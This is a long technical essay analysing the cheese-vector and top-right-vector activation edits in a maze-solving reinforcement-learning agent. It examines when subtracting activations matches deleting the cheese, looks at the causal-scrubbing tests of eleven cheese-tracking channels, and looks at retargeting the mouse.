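Overlap also does no harm if the effects add. A convolution is a weighted sum, so the cheese contributes the same amount whatever the mouse contributes. Interaction can come only from the nonlinear steps, which are max-pooling and the ReLUs. A ReLU can produce interaction only if its input is positive in some of the four combinations of cheese and mouse position and negative in others. If the input is positive in all four, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and if it is negative in all four, the ReLU outputs zero each time.

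Some indirect evidence suggests that the cheese's effect at this layer doesn't depend much on its surroundings. Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze still works in another with different walls if the cheese is in about the same place. Swapping the maze changes the tiles right next to the cheese and many others, whereas moving the mouse changes only two squares. If the vector still works after the maze is swapped, it should also work after most moves of the mouse.

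I would not put that as strongly as it sounds, however.

The network may respond more strongly to the mouse than to any wall, since the right move depends on where the mouse is. A mouse can also ignore the cheese and still have different action probabilities than it would if the cheese were deleted.

### What a ReLU does to the cancellation

We can see how subtraction can fail by looking at single activations. Let $c$ be 1 if the cheese is in the picture and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be 1 if the mouse is near the cheese and 0 otherwise. Suppose the mouse starts far from the cheese, so the vector comes from a picture with $a=0$, and has since walked up to the cheese, so now $a=1$.

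An activation equal to $\text{ReLU}(c+a-1)$ is positive only when the cheese and the mouse are both there. At the start, it is $\text{ReLU}(0)=0$ with cheese and $\text{ReLU}(-1)=0$ without, so its entry in the cheese vector is 0. Near the cheese, it is $\text{ReLU}(1)=1$, and subtracting 0 leaves 1, whereas deleting the cheese would give $\text{ReLU}(0)=0$. Subtraction doesn't remove the cheese's effect on this activation because the effect appears only when the mouse is near the cheese, and the researchers computed the vector with the mouse at the start.

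The activation $\text{ReLU}(c-a)$ responds to the cheese unless the mouse is near it. At the start it is 1 with cheese and 0 without, so its entry in the vector is 1. When the mouse is near the cheese, the activation is $\text{ReLU}(0)=0$, and subtracting 1 gives −1. Deleting the cheese would give $\text{ReLU}(-1)=0$, so subtraction overshoots by removing an effect that the cheese no longer has.

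The table adds $\text{ReLU}(c+a)$, which responds to both objects but never crosses zero in a way that matters, so subtraction is exact.

| Activation | Entry in the cheese vector | Near the cheese, unedited | After subtraction | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(c+a)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(c+a-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\text{ReLU}(c-a)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The trace and the overshoot are equally large, but if the next step is another ReLU, it removes only the overshoot. The ReLU turns both −1 and 0 into 0, but passes the trace on in full because the trace is positive.

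In the maze network, the overshoot disappears only in the $F$ part of the next residual block, $x+F(x)$. The skip connection carries the overshoot forward, so the block's output is 1 lower than it would be after deletion. The third IMPALA block starts with a convolution that has no ReLU before it. If that convolution has a weight of 0.5 for this activation, it adds −0.5 to a sum where deletion would have added nothing.

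A ReLU also removes an overshoot only if the activation without cheese is zero or negative. If the correct value is 2 and subtraction gives 1, both are positive and the ReLU leaves the error unchanged. Channel 55, which tracks the cheese, usually has negative activations where there is no cheese, so an overshoot there only pushes them further below zero, and the ReLU removes it.

This might also explain why tuning the coefficient $\alpha$ made so little difference. Once an activation is below zero, subtracting more doesn't change the ReLU's output. The skip connection would still carry the extra amount, so this explanation works only if the later layers depend little on negative values there.

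### No way around the edited layer

The derivation assumes that the later layers receive information about the cheese only through the edited activations. If the information also reaches them another way, the network can still act on the cheese even when the edited layer's activations exactly match those it would have without the cheese.

In a network with skip connections, it matters where the vector is subtracted. Suppose a block receives an activation that the cheese raises by 1, and $F$ adds another 0.3 because of the cheese. Subtracting the cheese's effect from the output of $F$, before the addition, removes only the 0.3, because the skip connection still carries the other 1. Mini and colleagues subtracted the vector after the addition, so it includes the full 1.3.

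The subtraction also covered all 128 channels. If it had covered only a few, the others would still have carried the cheese's effect. The network also has no memory, so nothing from an earlier step can reach the later layers. An agent with memory could have stored the cheese's position before the subtraction began, and a perfect edit to the current picture's activations wouldn't remove it.

So this condition does hold for the maze experiments, and any mismatch there has to come from the interaction term.

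### Does the layer mark where planning begins?

In a discussion of the maze results, one commenter expected subtraction to work almost anywhere in the network. At the pixel level, the cheese vector is the picture with cheese minus the picture without it, so subtracting it from the picture with cheese has the same result as deleting the cheese. The commenter expected much the same at later layers where the network is still mostly decoding the image. Subtraction would then stop working at the layer where the agent has started to plan its moves.

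The start of this argument is right, and algebra extends it one step. The first convolution is a weighted sum with no nonlinear step before it, so the cheese adds the same numbers to its output wherever the mouse is. Subtracting those numbers has exactly the same effect on that output as deleting the cheese, whichever square the mouse is on (except the cheese's own, where the mouse would cover it). The cheese's effect can first depend on the mouse's position at the max-pooling that follows.

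After that, receptive fields grow and the guarantee weakens. The distances below again assume 3-by-3 pooling windows with a stride of 2.

| Where the vector is subtracted | Width of the receptive field | Distance that guarantees a match |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 1 pixel | none needed |
| First convolution | 3 pixels | none needed |
| End of the first IMPALA block | 21 pixels | about 8 tiles |
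| The layer Mini and colleagues edited | 45 pixels | about 18 tiles |
| End of the second IMPALA block | 61 pixels | about 24 tiles |
| First convolution of the third block | 69 pixels | no guarantee, since the picture is 64 pixels wide |

We should therefore expect subtraction to match deletion perfectly at the first convolution and, on the whole, less well in later layers. Turner's recollection that only one layer, about halfway through the network, gave "interesting/good results" is hard to reconcile with this. Unless the code has a bug, subtraction at the first convolution must make the mouse act as if the cheese were gone.

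He may not have included the first convolution in his search, may have thought a perfect match at such an early layer was uninteresting, or may have misremembered. His recollection is weak evidence against the commenter's prediction for the early layers, and for at least one of them the arithmetic supporting the prediction is stronger evidence.

It is much more believable for the late layers. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found that many channels in the last convolutional layer amount to instructions to move, and such an instruction depends on where the mouse is. The route from the start is the same for the cheese and the corner until the decision square, so the instructions at the start are much the same with and without cheese, and the vector contains almost nothing to subtract.

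The result could be worse if the paths divide at the start itself. If the cheese changes the instruction there from "right" to "up", the vector is +1 for up and −1 for right, and subtracting it pushes the mouse to the right at every square. If the path to the cheese turns right later in the maze, subtraction would then send the mouse toward the cheese. This example simplifies the last layer, but it shows why a vector from one square works poorly once the activations encode moves.

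Even if subtraction does stop working at a definite layer, the commenter's conclusion about planning is premature. The effects of the cheese and the mouse no longer simply add at that layer, but this can happen without any planning. For example, if the mouse and the cheese are side by side, max-pooling may make their effects interact by keeping the larger of two values and discarding the other.

A network could also do most of its planning without any interaction between the mouse's position and the cheese's. It could start at the cheese and work outward along the corridors, computing the distance from the cheese to every square in the maze. It would need the mouse's position only at the end, to choose the neighboring square with the smallest distance. Subtraction would match deletion until that last step and fail there. Nobody has shown that the maze network works like this, but the possibility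 means that a failure of subtraction is better evidence of where the network combines the two positions than of where it plans.

No published test appears to go through the layers one by one. Mini and colleagues report the cheese vector at a single layer, and the only record of Turner's search is a remark in a discussion. Such a test would only require running the existing network, with no further training. One would compute a cheese vector at each layer, subtract it with the mouse on every free square, and compare the action probabilities with those after deleting the cheese. Plotting the differences against the mouse's distance from the cheese would separate the matches that the architecture guarantees from those that depend on what the network learned.

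## How closely subtraction matched deletion in the mazes

Mini and colleagues tested the cheese vector in 100 mazes. Procgen builds each maze from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same maze. The researchers used seeds 0 to 99. At the decision square, they compared the network's action probabilities with and without subtracting the cheese vector.

The median probability of the move toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the move toward the corner rose substantially, and the probability of other actions, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. Subtraction noticeably raised the probability of going for the cheese in only one maze, seed 16, where the increase was 0.005.

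The researchers worried that subtracting the cheese vector had simply damaged the network, and that any disturbance of that size would stop the mouse from seeking the cheese. As a control, they instead added random numbers about as large as the vector's entries. In the maze they show, the arrows became short and scattered, and the mouse no longer had a coherent route to anywhere. With the cheese vector subtracted, the mouse still walked competently to the other side of the maze.

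The control isn't perfectly matched, because it puts random numbers of the same size in all 32,768 activations, while the cheese vector is zero outside the cheese's footprint. The control therefore disturbs the network more in total. Damage is also a poor explanation because the median probability of moving toward the cheese after subtraction is lower than it would be if the network had lost all information and chose among its 15 outputs at random. That probability would be 3/15 = 0.20 if the cheese lay to the left or right, since three outputs stand for each of those moves, and 1/15 = 0.07 if it lay up or down, and the median is below both.

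### Ignoring the cheese is not the same as matching deletion

A mouse that avoided cheese would also rarely step toward it, so the drop to 0.03 doesn't show whether the mouse is avoiding the cheese or acting as if it were gone.

Checking whether subtraction matches deletion requires the probability of the same move after the cheese is deleted. Suppose that probability is 0.10, because the mouse sometimes wanders into side corridors even without cheese. Then the 0.03 after subtraction is too low, and subtraction has made the mouse enter the corridor less often than it would with the cheese deleted. If deletion also gives 0.03, the two interventions agree on that move. The 100-maze experiment can't show which is true, because it compares the edited network with the unedited one, and both received pictures with cheese.

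The arrow plots are also easy to misread, because losing an attraction to the cheese can look like being repelled by it. When the arrows show the change that subtraction makes, they point away from the cheese either way. The arrows after subtraction can be misleading too. If the cheese is at the end of a blind alley, a mouse that can't detect it has no reason to stay in the alley, so its arrows lead out, away from the cheese, just as they would if it avoided cheese.

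### Three mazes compared directly

Mini and colleagues compared subtraction with deletion directly in a few mazes. They plotted the arrows for the unedited network with no cheese in the maze, the arrows with cheese present and the vector subtracted, and the difference between the two. The difference is almost blank in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7.

The researchers report that the two conditions are "often" equivalent and that "a few" mazes are exceptions, but they give no count and no average over mazes. Three plots aren't enough to estimate either, because people choose plots to illustrate a point. The researchers also describe the result inconsistently. In the paper, they conclude that subtraction "probably" removes the ability to see cheese at a location. In their earlier forum write-up, they first say that subtraction does not produce a mouse that acts as if it can't see the cheese,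 and later that it often basically does.

The three mazes differ greatly in size, which matters because the architecture guarantees a match only if the cheese is at least 16 tiles from both the mouse's starting square and its current one.

| Maze | Size in tiles | Greatest possible distance along one axis | Subtraction compared with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 13 by 13 | 12 tiles | nearly identical |
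| Seed 12 | 23 by 23 | 22 tiles | nearly identical |
| Seed 7 | 5 by 5 | 4 tiles | visibly different |

(The size of seed 0 is an inference: the researchers group it with mazes "of the same size", three of which they label 13 by 13 elsewhere.)

The match in seed 0 is better evidence about what this network learned than the match in seed 12, although seed 12's looks more impressive because its maze is bigger. In a maze that large, the architecture may force part of the match, depending on where the cheese is. In seed 0, nothing forces the interventions to agree except on the starting square.

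In seed 7, a small U-shaped maze, subtraction doesn't match deletion exactly, but the mouse doesn't go back to chasing the cheese. The two arrow plots look broadly alike, with arrows following the corridor in both, and the disagreement is easiest to see in the difference plot.

Overlapping footprints could explain this. The 5 by 5 maze takes up only about 3 by 3 cells of a channel's 16 by 16 grid, while an object near the middle of the picture can influence a 10 by 10 block. In seed 7, the footprints of the mouse and the cheese both cover all the activations over the maze, wherever the mouse stands, so an interaction term can arise in every one of them.

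Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't fully account for seed 0. The mouse can stand right next to the cheese in that maze too, and the footprints then overlap just as much, yet the difference plot stays nearly blank. So overlap is necessary for a mismatch but evidently not sufficient. Something else about small mazes, or about seed 7 in particular, may also contribute. For example, if the mouse is less sure of its way in seed 7 when there is no cheese, an error of the same size in the activations would change its probabilities more.

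If this explanation is correct, mismatches should on average be larger in 5 by 5 mazes than in 23 by 23 mazes, which would be easy to check.

### Scoring a match

Checking this over many mazes requires a number, because nobody can compare thousands of arrow plots by eye. An obvious choice is the *total variation distance* between two sets of action probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ at a square $s$:

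$$d_s(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi_1(a\mid s)-\pi_2(a\mid s)\big|$$

This is the share of probability that has to move from one action to another to turn $\pi_1$ into $\pi_2$. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two have no action in common. Unlike the arrows, it reflects all five actions. Mini and colleagues averaged this kind of distance over all the free squares of a maze to measure the effect of a different edit.

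The average can be small even when the mouse's route changes completely. Suppose a maze has 100 free squares and two versions of the network give the same move probabilities on 99 of them. At the decision square, one gives the move toward the cheese a probability of 0.81 and the other gives it 0.03, with the difference going to the move toward the corner. The distance there is 0.78, so the average over the maze is only 0.78/100, or 0.78%, even though one mouse usually goes to the cheese and the other almost never does.

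The same average could also come from a change of 0.78 percentage points at every square. If that change slightly raised the chance of stepping backward, the mouse would reach the same destination a little later. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that their statistic doesn't distinguish many small changes from a few at pivotal squares.

In a discussion of the maze results, one commenter suggested comparing where the agent ends up over time. A table can describe the mouse's behavior, with a row for each square listing the probabilities of moving from there to each other square in one step. This table is the *transition matrix* $T$ of a Markov chain, a process in which the next position depends only on the current one. The maze agent fits this description because its network has no memory. $T^k$, the matrix raised to the power $k$, gives the probabilities for $k$ steps. After enough steps, these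 settle to the *stationary distribution*, the share of time the mouse spends on each square in the long run.

The calculation takes little compute. A mouse can reach at most five squares in one step, counting the one it is on, so nearly all the entries in $T$ are zero. Drawing the arrow plot already requires running the network on every square, which gives all the probabilities needed.

In the example, this method would show a large difference for the fork and almost none for the scattered backward steps. It also gives little weight to squares the mouse rarely visits, whereas a plain average counts all squares equally. However, the stationary distribution ignores where the mouse started and when the episode ends. Comparing the mouse's position after, say, 50 or 200 steps from the usual starting square would be closer to a real run. The comparison would also have to treat the cheese's square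 the same way in both conditions, either ending the run there or letting the mouse walk on.

Neither measure deals with mazes where the cheese makes no difference in the first place. If the mouse was heading for the corner anyway, deletion changes nothing, and subtraction gets a perfect score for also changing nothing. One could correct for this by dividing by the effect that deletion has:

$$\text{mismatch}=\frac{d(\pi_{\text{subtraction}},\,\pi_{\text{deletion}})}{d(\pi_{\text{unedited}},\,\pi_{\text{deletion}})}$$

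A mismatch of 0 is a perfect match, 1 means that subtraction leaves the mouse as far from its cheese-free behavior as doing nothing would, and anything above 1 means that subtraction leaves it farther away. Suppose the probability of moving toward the cheese at a fork is 0.81 in the unedited network, 0.03 after subtraction and 0.05 after deletion, and only one other action's probability changes. The mismatch there is 0.02/0.76, or about 3%. If the probability after deletion were 0.40, the mismatch would be 0.37/0.41, or 90%, even though the mouse would be just as unlikely to move toward the cheese after subtraction. No published figure of this kind exists for the maze agent, although computing one would require only the trained network and some mazes.

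### Using a vector from another maze

Peli Grietzer suggested that the cheese vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the picture. If so, a vector from one maze should work in any other maze with cheese at the same place, whatever the walls look like. The researchers tested this prediction.

The vector from seed 0 also works in seed 795, where the cheese is in the same place but the corridors are different. This is a fairly easy test, because the unedited mouse was only weakly drawn to the cheese there. Mini and colleagues plot the result beside a cheese-free run of the same maze, but they claim only that the mouse ignores the cheese.

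Transfer often works even if the cheese is up to two tiles away in each direction. This is plausible because two tiles are only 1.3 cells on the edited layer's 16 by 16 grid, so the vector still lands mostly on the activations that the cheese affects. But a vector that is a cell out of place should leave some of the cheese's effect behind and change some activations that the cheese didn't affect. It could easily stop the mouse from pursuing the cheese without matching deletion.

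Subtracting the vector computed from seed 0 has no visible effect in seed 3. The layouts of the two mazes made this likely. Seed 3 is a 5 by 5 maze in the middle of the picture, surrounded by solid wall. The cheese in seed 0 is toward the left of a much wider maze, so the same position in seed 3 may well be inside the wall.

This failure is useful as a control. The vector from seed 0 is a real cheese vector with the usual size and structure, unlike the random numbers, and it did not disrupt the network. That makes it harder to argue that subtracting the right vector works by general disruption. However, seed 3 is only one maze, and other edits also have less effect in small mazes.

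### The other agents

Turner checked whether the cheese vector works in the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. He had avoided looking at them beforehand to keep his prediction fair, and gave an 80% chance that the technique would clearly work in at least seven.

Turner reports that subtracting the cheese vector works in every agent except the 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 agents. The 1 by 1 agent never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The 2 by 2 agent seldom does, so its result is ambiguous. The success in the other agents makes it unlikely that the cheese vector is a quirk of one training run, although the networks share an architecture and a training method, and Turner edited the same layer in each.

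By "work" he meant that, in mazes where the agent goes to the cheese, subtraction substantially reduces the number of arrows pointing toward it. This again tests whether the mouse ignores the cheese, though an agent that fled from cheese would also pass easily.

In the maze that Turner plotted for the 14 by 14 agent, the unedited agent goes to the cheese from all the way across the maze, but after subtraction it weakly avoids the cheese. He calls this result "less clean" and suggests that a smaller coefficient might suit this agent better. If the agent is really avoiding the cheese, subtraction has removed more of the cheese's influence than was there. But the agent may also walk away from that part of the maze when there is no cheese, so only a comparison with deletion could settle which is happening.

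*Adding* the cheese vector makes the 6 by 6 agent seek cheese more in seed 0, but does almost nothing to the 5 by 5 agent.

### Adding a corridor that isn't there

Adding the cheese vector to the 5 by 5 agent barely changed the mouse's probability of going to the cheese over the 100 mazes. The median probability at the decision square was 0.81, so there was room for an increase. This result didn't fit the researchers' first guess that the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese, since adding it should then have raised the probability.

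Turner later found a vector with the opposite pattern. A colleague had argued that if editing activations were as promising as Turner thought, the maze should have more than one useful vector. Turner agreed, and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. Several attempts in January had failed. This time he thought for five minutes, and his first idea worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

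The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. Often the highest and rightmost square that the mouse can reach is some way below the true top-right corner of the maze. The closer it is to that corner, the more strongly the mouse heads there. Turner therefore made a second version of each maze, $m'$, with an extra corridor leading to the corner. The *top-right vector* is the difference in activations between the two versions, with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese left where it was:

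$$t(m,c)=A(m',c,p_0)-A(m,c,p_0)$$

(This follows the appendix of the paper by Mini and colleagues and Turner's description. The formula in the main text of the paper subtracts in the opposite order and leaves the cheese out of one picture. Adding that vector would take away the effect of the corridor and strengthen the effect of the cheese, which can't be what they did.)

In seed 0, the unedited mouse settled well below the top-right region. When Turner added the vector, the mouse went up to the corner instead, as it did in seeds 2 and 22. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector raised the probability of moving toward the corner at the decision square. The vector usually has less effect in smaller mazes, and it has none in the 3 by 3 maze of seed 1.

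The size of the edit matters in some ranges and not in others. In seed 0, adding half the vector has a minor effect, and adding all of it has a strong one. Adding five times the vector has little further effect. At ten times, most of the mouse's behavior is still reasonable, which puzzled Turner, but at 20 times the mouse tends to go down or left and no longer behaves reasonably.

Adding the top-right vector imitates putting something into the picture, whereas subtracting the cheese vector imitates taking something out. The algebra is the same in both cases, so adding the top-right vector on the starting square must have exactly the same effect as opening the corridor. On other squares, the effects can differ.

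Turner shows that actually opening the corridor attracts the mouse more strongly to the top right, as adding the vector does, but he doesn't plot the difference between the two. They couldn't match completely over a whole run, because the vector doesn't remove any walls and the mouse still can't walk down the missing corridor. A fair comparison would cover only the squares that are open in both mazes. As with the cheese, there is good evidence that the edit has the intended kind of effect, but much less evidence that it matches the effect of changing the picture.

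The top-right vector from seed 0 also works in seed 2. In seed 28 it seems to send the mouse up and then right, but not quite to the corner. When Turner added the vector from seed 1, a small maze, in seed 60, a larger one, the mouse navigated competently to the center. This is likely because the small maze sits in the middle of its picture, so its top-right corner is near the center of the larger maze. If so, this vector also depends on a place in the picture, and "top-right" is a slightly misleading name for it.

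One can subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector at the same time. The mouse then ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, and Turner describes the effects as roughly additive. A commenter put this more exactly. If $\Delta(s,t)$ is the change in the network's output after adding $s$ cheese vectors and $t$ top-right vectors, the claim is that

$$\Delta(-1,1)\approx\Delta(-1,0)+\Delta(0,1)$$

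This can't hold in general for probabilities. If each edit alone raises the probability of the corner-ward move from 0.3 to 0.8, adding the two increases would give 1.3. It could hold for the scores that the network converts into probabilities, but the published evidence consists of arrow plots. The combination is also an easy case, because ignoring the cheese and going to the corner require the same move at the decision square. It does show that the two edits don't destroy each other's effects, which surprised the researchers.

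### Why one direction works and the other doesn't

Subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make the mouse avoid the corner, and adding the cheese vector doesn't make the 5 by 5 agent seek cheese more strongly. Some of this asymmetry comes from how the researchers built the vectors. The table shows the result of each edit in the mazes they used.

| Edit | Activations on the starting square | Effect on the mouse |
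|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | the same as without cheese | mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | the cheese's effect twice over | almost none in the 5 by 5 agent |
| Add the top-right vector | the same as with the corridor open | heads more strongly for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | the corridor's effect removed, though there was no corridor | almost none |

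The two edits that work turn the activations for one real picture into those for another. The other two move the activations in the opposite direction, to a state that neither picture produces.

The edits that failed would therefore have to work on the starting square if one applied them to the other version of the maze. Adding the cheese vector in a maze with no cheese must make the mouse act as if there were cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze with an open corridor must make it act as if the corridor were closed. The published experiments don't cover how far this extends to other squares.

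If all the later layers were linear, adding a vector would change the action scores by exactly as much as subtracting it, in the opposite direction. It doesn't, so something nonlinear in those layers must weaken the effect of the edits that fail.

One proposal is that the vectors change what the network perceives. Adding the top-right vector makes a path seem to exist where there is none, but subtracting it does nothing because there was no such path to remove. Likewise, the network already detects the cheese, so strengthening that signal gives it no new information. This proposal applies Grietzer's hypothesis about the cheese vector to both cases, and it also explains how the cheese vector transfers between mazes.

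A commenter objected that this depends on what the edited activations represent. The network might use the path to compute how strongly to favor the top right, and the vector might change the strength of that preference rather than the detection of the path. If so, subtracting the vector should weaken the mouse's attraction to the corner whether or not a path exists. Subtraction failed to do this, which is some evidence that this layer is closer to detecting paths than to weighing destinations. The commenter expected the asymmetry to weaken or disappear at a later layer, where the network might weigh destinations.

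A second proposal is that the ReLUs can remove the effect of subtracting the vector. Suppose an activation is −0.2 when the corridor is closed and 0.6 when it is open, so its entry in the top-right vector is 0.8. Adding the vector to the closed maze gives 0.6, which the next ReLU passes on. Subtracting it gives −1.0, which the ReLU turns into 0, just as it does with −0.2, so the subtraction has an effect only through the skip connection.

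This explains the top-right vector better than it explains the cheese vector. If the cheese raises an activation from −0.2 to 0.6, adding the vector again gives 1.4, and a ReLU passes that on in full. Something later would have to impose a ceiling. A network can build one from two ReLUs, for example with

$$\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x-0.6)$$

which gives 0 for −0.2, 0.6 for 0.6 and still only 0.6 for 1.4. Whether the maze network contains anything like this is unknown. It would be a reasonable thing to learn, since no training maze had two pieces of cheese in one place, and a detector needs only to register that there is one.

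The two proposals are compatible, because the perceptual one describes how the network treats a signal that is already present or already absent, and the ReLUs could produce that behavior. The 6 by 6 agent is evidence against any version that makes the asymmetry inevitable, because it has the same architecture and responds to an added cheese vector, at least in seed 0. Whatever limits the effect in the 5 by 5 agent must therefore depend partly on the weights it learned.

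The commenter who raised the objection also suggested finding the limit by adding the vector in small steps, from slightly negative to slightly positive multiples, and recording how the output of each of the next few layers changes. A layer whose response bends near zero would be a good candidate for where the unsuccessful edits lose their effect. If none of the nearby layers bends there, the cause is further along in the network.

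## Which activations carry the cheese's location

The cheese vector covers all 32,768 activations at the edited layer, so subtracting it doesn't require knowing which of them matter. To find out, Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the vector affects. His colleagues had built a maze editor and a viewer that redrew a channel's 16 by 16 grid of activations whenever someone changed the maze. In channel 55, the activations are about 0.6 where the cheese is and usually about −0.2 elsewhere, and the positive patch moves with the cheese.

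Grietzer then set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. Each time, the mouse was slightly less drawn to the cheese, and its behavior didn't otherwise change. Subtracting the full vector almost eliminates moves from the decision square toward the cheese.

Zeroing the channel was a strong enough edit to show what it does. The ReLU in the next block turns the channel's no-cheese value of −0.2 into 0, so along that route, zeroing has nearly the same effect on this channel as removing the cheese from the picture. Most of the cheese-seeking must therefore have depended on other channels.

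### Eleven channels

Grietzer and Turner inspected all 128 channels by eye and found ten more that track the cheese's location: 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

The eleven channels are unusual because the cheese stands out so clearly in them from the walls and the mouse. Their activations also move with the cheese, but this is true of any convolution's response to it. A search by eye would miss a channel where the walls produce large activations and the cheese adds only a little, though later layers could still use that small addition.

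### Swapping in activations from another maze

Mini and colleagues proposed that these eleven channels affect the mouse only through the cheese's position in the picture. They tested this with *causal scrubbing*, a method Lawrence Chan and co-workers described in 2022. If part of a network depends on only one feature of the input, randomizing everything else about the input should not change what that part contributes.

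The resampling went as follows:

1. Take a maze A and generate a second maze, B, with different walls but with the cheese at the same place in the picture.
2. Run the network on B and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Put the mouse on a free square of A and run the network up to the edited layer. Overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values, leave the other 117 alone, and finish the run.
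4. Do this for every free square of A and compare the action probabilities with those of the unedited network.
5. Repeat the test with a maze B whose cheese is somewhere else.

If the hypothesis is right, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the mouse should act at least partly as if the cheese were there. ("Partly" because the other 117 channels still come from A and may also carry some information about its cheese.)

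The stored values also stay fixed as the mouse moves around A, so the swap tests whether these channels need to change with the mouse's position. This is close to the question of whether subtraction matches deletion. If the later layers used these channels to track the mouse's approach to the cheese, freezing them would change the mouse's behavior even with the cheese in the right place.

In the mazes that Mini and colleagues plot, swapping in stored activations from a maze with cheese in the same place leaves the arrows almost unchanged. If the stored activations come from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse goes there instead. If they come from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually ignores both cheese locations and heads for the top right, as it often does when real cheese is far from that corner.

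Across 200 mazes, swapping in the channels' activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Swapping in activations from a maze with cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The second figure would be zero if the channels affected the mouse only through the cheese's location, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect it through something else.

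It is harder to say whether 40% is a lot, because the preferred action can stay the same even when the cheese appears to have moved. The best move may be the same for the new location, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway. A useful comparison would be how often the preferred action changes when someone actually moves the cheese, but the paper doesn't report that figure.

### Weaker than expected

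A second test covered every free square in 30 mazes and measured the average change in the action probabilities. As a control, the researchers did the same with eleven channels picked at random from the rest.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

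The cheese's location matters in the top row but makes no clear difference in the bottom row, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the 0.88% figure should have been close to zero, and it is higher than the figure for random channels, which the hypothesis does not cover. Mini and colleagues say the results are "somewhat weaker than expected" for an entirely accurate hypothesis.

They suggest that the channels they picked may have a large effect on the mouse in general. A little evidence supports this. When they swapped channel 55 alone, the probabilities changed by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and by 0.31% with it elsewhere. For channel 52, picked at random, both changes were 0.06%. A large general effect would explain why the eleven channels outdo random ones, but not what they carry besides the cheese's location.

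The cheese's location also appears to matter more at the decision square than across whole mazes. At the decision square, swaps that kept the cheese in place changed the preferred action about a quarter as often as swaps that moved it (11% against 40%). Averaged over whole mazes, they had 70% as much effect (0.88% against 1.26%). An average over all squares can obscure a change at a fork, so the decision-square test is probably the better guide to which goal the mouse pursues. But the small changes in the corridors also matter when judging how closely an intervention matches deleting the cheese.

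### Drawing the mouse to a chosen place

If the later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, editing the channels should send the mouse somewhere else. Turner suspected that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in that channel to +5.5, about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

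This is called *retargeting*. It is fairly reliable when the target is in the upper right and less so elsewhere, and in some mazes the most probable path doesn't change. The researchers tuned the size of the edit by hand on one maze, seed 0.

The background of about −0.2 seems to matter little. Retargeting worked about as well when the researchers replaced the whole channel with an artificial grid that was −0.2 everywhere except one large positive value at the target. The main side effect was apparently a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the new grid removed the positive patch at the cheese's location.

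To measure retargeting, they removed the cheese from each maze, aimed the edit at every free square in turn, and calculated the probability of each move on the direct path from the start to that square. They then took the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $a_i$ is the move from square $s_i$ to the next square on the path. Without the root, distant squares would score worse simply because more probabilities are multiplied together.

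On 13 by 13 mazes, editing only channel 55 gave an average of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels improved the average to 0.695, even though each edit used a much smaller value (+1.0).

These averages don't show how often the mouse would reach the target. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the mouse makes the right move with probability 0.95 at 19 of them but only 0.02 at the other, a fork. The path still scores 0.78, which is above both averages, although the mouse almost always takes the wrong turn.

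The score falls as the target gets farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. But the unedited mouse is also less likely to go to those targets. Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it, and found that the edit raised the score on average at every distance.

### What the eleven channels leave out

The researchers also put real cheese on each target square without editing the network. This drew the mouse there more strongly than any of their edits did. They infer that the network has "additional unidentified" cheese-seeking mechanisms beyond the eleven channels, because otherwise the edits would probably have worked as well as real cheese.

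The inference is reasonable, but the edits were also crude imitations of cheese. Real cheese produces a patch of activations whose shape and size differ between channels, whereas the edit put the same number into one cell of each channel. That difference alone could make an edit less effective than real cheese, even if the eleven channels carried all the information about the cheese's location.

The random channels in the resampling test don't rule out other important channels either. Moving the cheese made no clear difference to them, so most channels outside the eleven probably contribute little. But a random set of eleven could easily miss any that contribute more. If three of the remaining 117 channels were important, a random set would miss all three about three times in four.

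A cleaner test would subtract the cheese vector in only the eleven channels. Let $v_{11}$ be the part of the vector in those channels and $v_{117}$ the rest. On the starting square,

$$A(m,c,p_0)-v_{11}=A(m,\varnothing,p_0)+v_{117}$$

so the mouse would act as it does after deletion, except for whatever the cheese still does through the other 117 channels. If the result matched deletion, those channels wouldn't matter on that square. If the mouse still went for the cheese, they would. The published experiments don't include this edit.

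Subtracting the full vector removes $v_{117}$ as well, so its success gives no information about how many channels carry the cheese's location.

### Before the edited layer

Later studies have looked at other layers. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the channels of a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In the first convolution, they found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners, but none that obviously responded to the mouse or the cheese. In a convolution in the next IMPALA block, they found several channels that marked the mouse's position, but none that singled out the cheese.

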